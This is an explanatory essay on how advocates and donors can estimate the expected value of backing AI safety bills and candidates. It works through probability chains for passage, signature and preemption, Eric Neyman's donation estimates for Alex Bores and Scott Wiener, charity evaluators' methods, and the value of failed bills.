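Advocates and donors have to choose which bills to support using only rough estimates of each bill's chance of passing. A bill that will probably fail may still be worth backing if it would do enough good, and their help may make little difference to one that is almost certain to pass.

### The expected benefit of a bill

A simple way to compare bills is to start with the good a bill would do if it were fully in force, and reduce that for everything that could stop or weaken it:

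Expected benefit = P(passes) × P(signed) × share of effect kept × P(not preempted) × benefit if fully in force

Veto points are often correlated, so each probability has to be conditional on the bill having cleared the earlier stages. The share of effect kept is an average over the versions that might become law, and it depends on what a supporter wants. Someone who cares only about outside audits would give California's SB 53 a share of zero, while someone who mainly wants published safety plans might give it 80%.

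Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state bill has a 60% chance of passing the legislature and a 50% chance of then getting the governor's signature. Bargaining will leave it with 60% of its effect on average, and the law has a 70% chance of escaping federal preemption. Its expected benefit is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126

or 12.6% of the full benefit. The governor looks like the main obstacle, but the other three factors alone would cut the benefit by about three-quarters.

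A campaign that raises the chance of a signature from 50% to 55% adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0126 to the probability that the law comes fully into force. If the law would be worth $100 million when fully in force, the campaign is worth up to $1.26 million.

A law's benefit is how much it improves on what would happen without it. If a similar law would pass three years later anyway, the earlier law adds only three years of benefit. If the governor had signed SB 1047, for example, developers would have had to publish safety plans only about a year sooner.

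### Where extra effort counts most

Effort at one veto point helps more when the bill is likely to clear the others. If the bill in the example had a 90% chance of passing the legislature instead of 60%, the same five-point gain with the governor would add 0.0189 to its overall chance of success instead of 0.0126. Once the legislature has passed the bill, the gain adds 0.021. This is a reason to save some money until a bill reaches the governor, though the governor may have decided by then.

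For a single bill, a gain of a given number of points is worth most at the weakest stage. Five extra points add 0.0126 at the governor's stage, 0.0105 in the legislature and 0.009 against preemption. The cost of gaining five points can vary far more than that between stages, so these figures aren't enough to decide where to spend.

A campaign may also be unable to change the outcome even when the probability is near 50%. For example, the governor may have already decided privately, leaving outsiders uncertain about a decision they can no longer influence. Supporters need to estimate how much their work would change the probability, separately from how high it is.

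Market prices sometimes suggest how much an action could change a bill's chances. Neyman's *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025) notes that Manifold's probability of Newsom signing SB 1047 fell from 50% to 35% on the news that Nancy Pelosi opposed it. If that fall measured her influence, keeping her neutral would have had three times the effect of the five-point campaign in the example. But traders may have treated her opposition partly as a sign of what other powerful Democrats already thought, and persuading her to stay silent wouldn't have changed their views.

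### A strong bill or a likely one

Sponsors often have to decide how much of a bill to give up for a better chance of passage. A full-strength bill with a 30% chance of becoming law has an expected benefit of 0.30. A half-strength version with an 80% chance has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so it is the better choice if nothing else differs.

The strong bill is better whenever its chance exceeds the weak bill's chance multiplied by the share of the strong bill's effect that the weak bill keeps. In this example, the ranking reverses if the strong bill's chance rises above 40%, if the weak bill's chance falls below 60%, or if the weak bill keeps less than 37.5% of the effect. The last of these is easy to overlook, because a bill can keep half its provisions and lose most of its effect if, say, nobody can check whether companies follow the plans they publish.

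Later attempts can also change the ranking. If a failed strong bill has a 50% chance of being followed by a half-strength law the next year, trying the strong bill first yields 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475, ignoring the delay. That is more than the weak bill's 0.40. But legislators might also strengthen a weak law later. If there is a 40% chance that they raise it to full strength, the weak bill yields 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.56.

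The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a weak law leads to stronger ones or prevents them. SB 53 seems to have helped Illinois go further but held New York back.

### Neyman's estimates for Bores and Wiener

Some donors support a bill's author instead of a bill. In October 2025, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, announced campaigns for the US House. Eric Neyman, who created Manifold's preemption market, published unusually detailed calculations of the effect of donating to each.

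In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025), he gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. Bores was running in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary decides the seat. Neyman then estimated how much money would raise that chance by one percentage point:

1. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
2. He guessed that one extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. That works out at about $190,000 per point.
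3. He thought that money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. This lowered the cost to about $75,000.
4. He subtracted 10% of the effect in case the donations provoked more spending by a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with a candidate. The final figure was about $85,000.

To estimate the value of a win, he first estimated that wise federal decisions on AI would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by five percentage points. He attributed a tenth of that reduction to Congress. He guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office. This gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. An $85,000 donation would therefore reduce the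 risk by about two in a million.

Wiener's odds depended on whether Pelosi, who held the seat, would retire. Neyman thought this was 60% likely, and gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and a 10% chance if she didn't. The overall chance was therefore 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 30%. He rated a first-day donation to Wiener at 75% of the value of a first-day donation to Bores. Of those 75 points, 58 came from raising Wiener's chance of winning, 6 from making Pelosi a little more likely to retire, and 11 from showing politicians that safety advocates would support someone who had fought for them.

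*Epistemic spot check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rebuilt the Bores model with ranges in place of single numbers. For money given later in 2025, it estimated with 50% confidence that one point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000. The cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. The post described Neyman's structure as reasonable but called the 10% discount for provoked opposition too small.

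By April 2026, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). But he thought $3,500 in donations would now increase that chance by only a little over 0.01 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 on the first day. Donations no longer had the special value of early money, and both sides had spent so much that another advertisement would make less difference.

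| Forecast | Date | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores wins | October 2025 | 20% | He lost | 0.04 |
| Bores wins | April 2026 | 30% | He lost | 0.09 |
| Pelosi retires | October 2025 | 60% | She retired | 0.16 |
| Wiener wins | October 2025 | 30% | He won | 0.49 |
| Wiener wins if Pelosi retires | October 2025 | 45% | He won | 0.30 |

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Wiener won his seat in November even though Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The two original forecasts of a win have an average score of 0.265, slightly worse than answering 50% to both, but two races are almost no evidence of Neyman's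 skill or lack of it. Bores's defeat also doesn't show that donating to him was a mistake, since Neyman had told donors that Bores would probably lose.

The spending is more informative. Neyman assumed that a super PAC would spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a group that favours regulation, spent $15 million for him, and Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher. Much of this money probably cancelled out. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that the super PAC would get involved however little Bores raised, so we can't conclude that Bores's donors provoked its spending.

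In December 2025, Neyman estimated that donations to Bores's campaign were about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He also guessed that creating one extra career in AI governance costs between $500,000 and $1 million. At his launch-day price, a whole seat corresponds to $8.5 million, which would fund about ten such careers. He thought those ten careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress.

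A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Neyman's post worried about Bores's talk of winning the AI race. The commenter was unsure whether Bores would be better than an average Democrat if he made weak or moderate rules more likely but strong ones less likely. Choosing between a strong bill and one that is more likely to pass involves the same tradeoff.

### How funders value policy campaigns

Charity evaluators have struggled with these calculations for years. GiveWell (2013) looked for evidence of what donors get for their money when they try to change policy. It found many claims of impact, but none was easy to assess, and the largest were generally the hardest. After asking several experts, including the lobbying researcher Frank Baumgartner, it concluded that it was unlikely to find any systematic study of returns. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has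 the same review on its website under the title *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*.

*Taxing tobacco*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects funders' numerical estimates of the chance that campaigns for tobacco taxes will succeed. In a rough calculation for Indonesia, Open Philanthropy gave a $1 million campaign a 10% chance of success and assumed that a win would bring the tax forward by three years. It estimated a cost of $30 per year of healthy life saved, which implies that a successful campaign would save about 333,000 such years. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, gave a campaign in Mongolia a 27.14% chance and estimated a cost of $51 per year of healthy life saved.

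A figure as exact as 27.14% looks like a success rate from past cases. If it is, it may overstate what a campaign adds, because some governments raise tobacco taxes without any campaign. If 15% would have done so anyway, for example, the campaign would add about 12 percentage points. If the $51 figure was calculated by attributing all 27 points to the campaign, the true cost would then be about $114.

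Charity Entrepreneurship found strong evidence that tobacco taxes work, but much weaker evidence that lobbying for them succeeds in poorer countries, where several campaigns often run at once and the government might have acted anyway.

Founders Pledge's *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy* adds a first question to the chain, whether someone else would have paid for the work. If there is a 40% chance that another donor would have funded the five-point campaign in full, its expected gain falls from 0.0126 to about 0.0076. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also points out that even when a policy changes, a funder can't be sure its grant was the cause.

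Founders Pledge deals with this partly by using different methods for different kinds of work. *Our approach to charity* separates interventions that researchers can test, such as vaccines, from "hits-based" work such as policy advocacy, where a few large successes have to make up for many failures. *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* explains how it rates charities whose benefits lie far in the future, using a method modelled on the Elo system from chess. A chess player's Elo rating depends on results against other rated players, so it measures only relative strength. Such ratings can rank grants when nobody can say how many lives each would save.

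A less ambitious method is to check a campaign against a list of factors that usually matter for success, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* recommends. In its example, a campaign to protect 2.5 million acres of public land, the goal was clearly worthwhile, but it was hard to judge whether the campaign could get regulators to act in time. A checklist can improve estimates of the political terms in the formula, but not of the benefit.

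Simple success rates are a poor substitute for any of these methods. In the 2026 elections, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, where they would have won without its help.

### What a failed bill is worth

So far, the formula treats a failed bill as worth nothing. A failure can also help or harm later efforts. If P is the chance that some version of the law takes effect, s is the average share of its effect that survives, and F is the value of a failed attempt, all relative to the full benefit, then

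Expected benefit = P × s + (1 − P) × F

In the earlier example, P is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 and s is 0.6. If a failure is worth 5% of the full benefit, the total rises from 0.126 to about 0.166. If a failure instead does harm equal to 5% of the full benefit, the total falls to about 0.087. Not trying would be better only if a failure did harm equal to more than about 16% of the full benefit.

The value of failure also affects how hard sponsors should push for a bill. If failure is useful, introducing a bill is more attractive, but sponsors gain less by turning a likely defeat into a win. If failure is harmful, they should introduce fewer bills and fight harder for each one.

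According to Neyman, some people argued that SB 1047 did net harm by stirring up the technology industry against AI safety laws, while others argued that its ideas survived and shaped later bills. He leaned towards the second view but wasn't sure.

Some direct evidence supports his view. SB 53 kept parts of SB 1047, and Neyman reports that Bores made AI safety his first priority after seeing Newsom veto the bill, so SB 1047's failure may have contributed to the RAISE Act. A sponsor also learns from a defeat which provisions the governor and the companies will tolerate, although an advocate could sometimes find that out more easily by asking.

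The argument that SB 1047's failure did harm is that opponents organised afterwards. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen set up Leading the Future in 2025 with $100 million to spend. In April 2026 Neyman heard from people working on AI policy in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions in case the group attacked them. But this opposition can't all be attributed to the bill's failure, because the industry would have had at least as much reason to organise if the bill had passed. The harm from a failed attempt is only the opposition it adds compared with not trying.

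By November that threat looked weaker. Wiener won, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, described ties to the industry as a liability for candidates. But Democrats did well generally that year, so the losses don't show that the super PACs' money backfired.

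### When published odds change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it describes. Neyman observed that politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who might win. Low odds can therefore reduce support for a candidate, and the same could happen to a bill if its allies decide to work on something more promising instead. High odds can also hurt a bill's chances if supporters conclude that it will pass without their help.

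Suppose a trusted forecaster's published probability affects a bill's chance of passing, so that the chance is 20% plus 0.4 times the published figure. If she publishes 20%, the chance becomes 28%, and if she publishes 60%, it becomes 44%. Only a forecast of about 33% would match the resulting chance, but an advocate who wants the bill to pass would do better to publish 60%. For most state bills, the effect of a forecast is probably small, since few legislators follow a prediction market with a dozen traders.

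Opponents can also use the odds. According to Neyman, Leading the Future attacked Bores mainly to make an example of him. Because he was already likely to lose, the group could expect to take credit for his defeat even if its advertisements made no difference. Neyman thought the attacks had improved Bores's chances by bringing him favourable news coverage. A super PAC that wants to look powerful has good reason to choose targets with low published odds, so publishing them may attract an attack.

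### The uncertain benefit

The benefit of an AI safety law is much more uncertain than the political probabilities in the formula. A forecaster who isn't sure whether a governor has a 30% or a 60% chance of signing could be wrong by a factor of two. An estimate of the law's benefit could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because it depends on how dangerous AI systems become and whether the law would prevent the harm. For tobacco taxes, by contrast, the health benefit is well established and the politics are more uncertain.

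Neyman's figure of 1 in 5,000 is the product of four guesses. If each could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be nine times too high or too low, which gives a range from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 45,000. *Epistemic spot check* stopped its analysis at the election result for this reason, noting that how much the result would reduce the risk of extinction is much harder to estimate.

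People disagree even about whether a law would do good or harm. Andrew Ng, for example, thought SB 1047 would do more harm than good, so he saw its veto as a gain. A donor who gives a law an 80% chance of doing some amount of good and a 20% chance of doing equal harm should count only 60% of that good. If the possible harm were four times as large as the good, the expected benefit would be zero, whatever the law's odds of passing.

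Uncertainty about a bill's benefit often doesn't affect the decision. When supporters compare two campaigns for the same bill, the benefit cancels out, so the ranking depends on the political factors. Supporters can also compare two versions of a bill without estimating the full benefit, as long as they can judge what share of the effect each version keeps. A donor choosing between an AI law and something unrelated, such as malaria prevention, does have to estimate the benefit.

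In that case, the donor can ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. Neyman's figures imply a cost of about $4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk removed. A commenter on his post had seen $100 million described as a good bet for the same reduction. By that standard, a donation to Bores would still have been worthwhile unless Neyman had overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than about 25.
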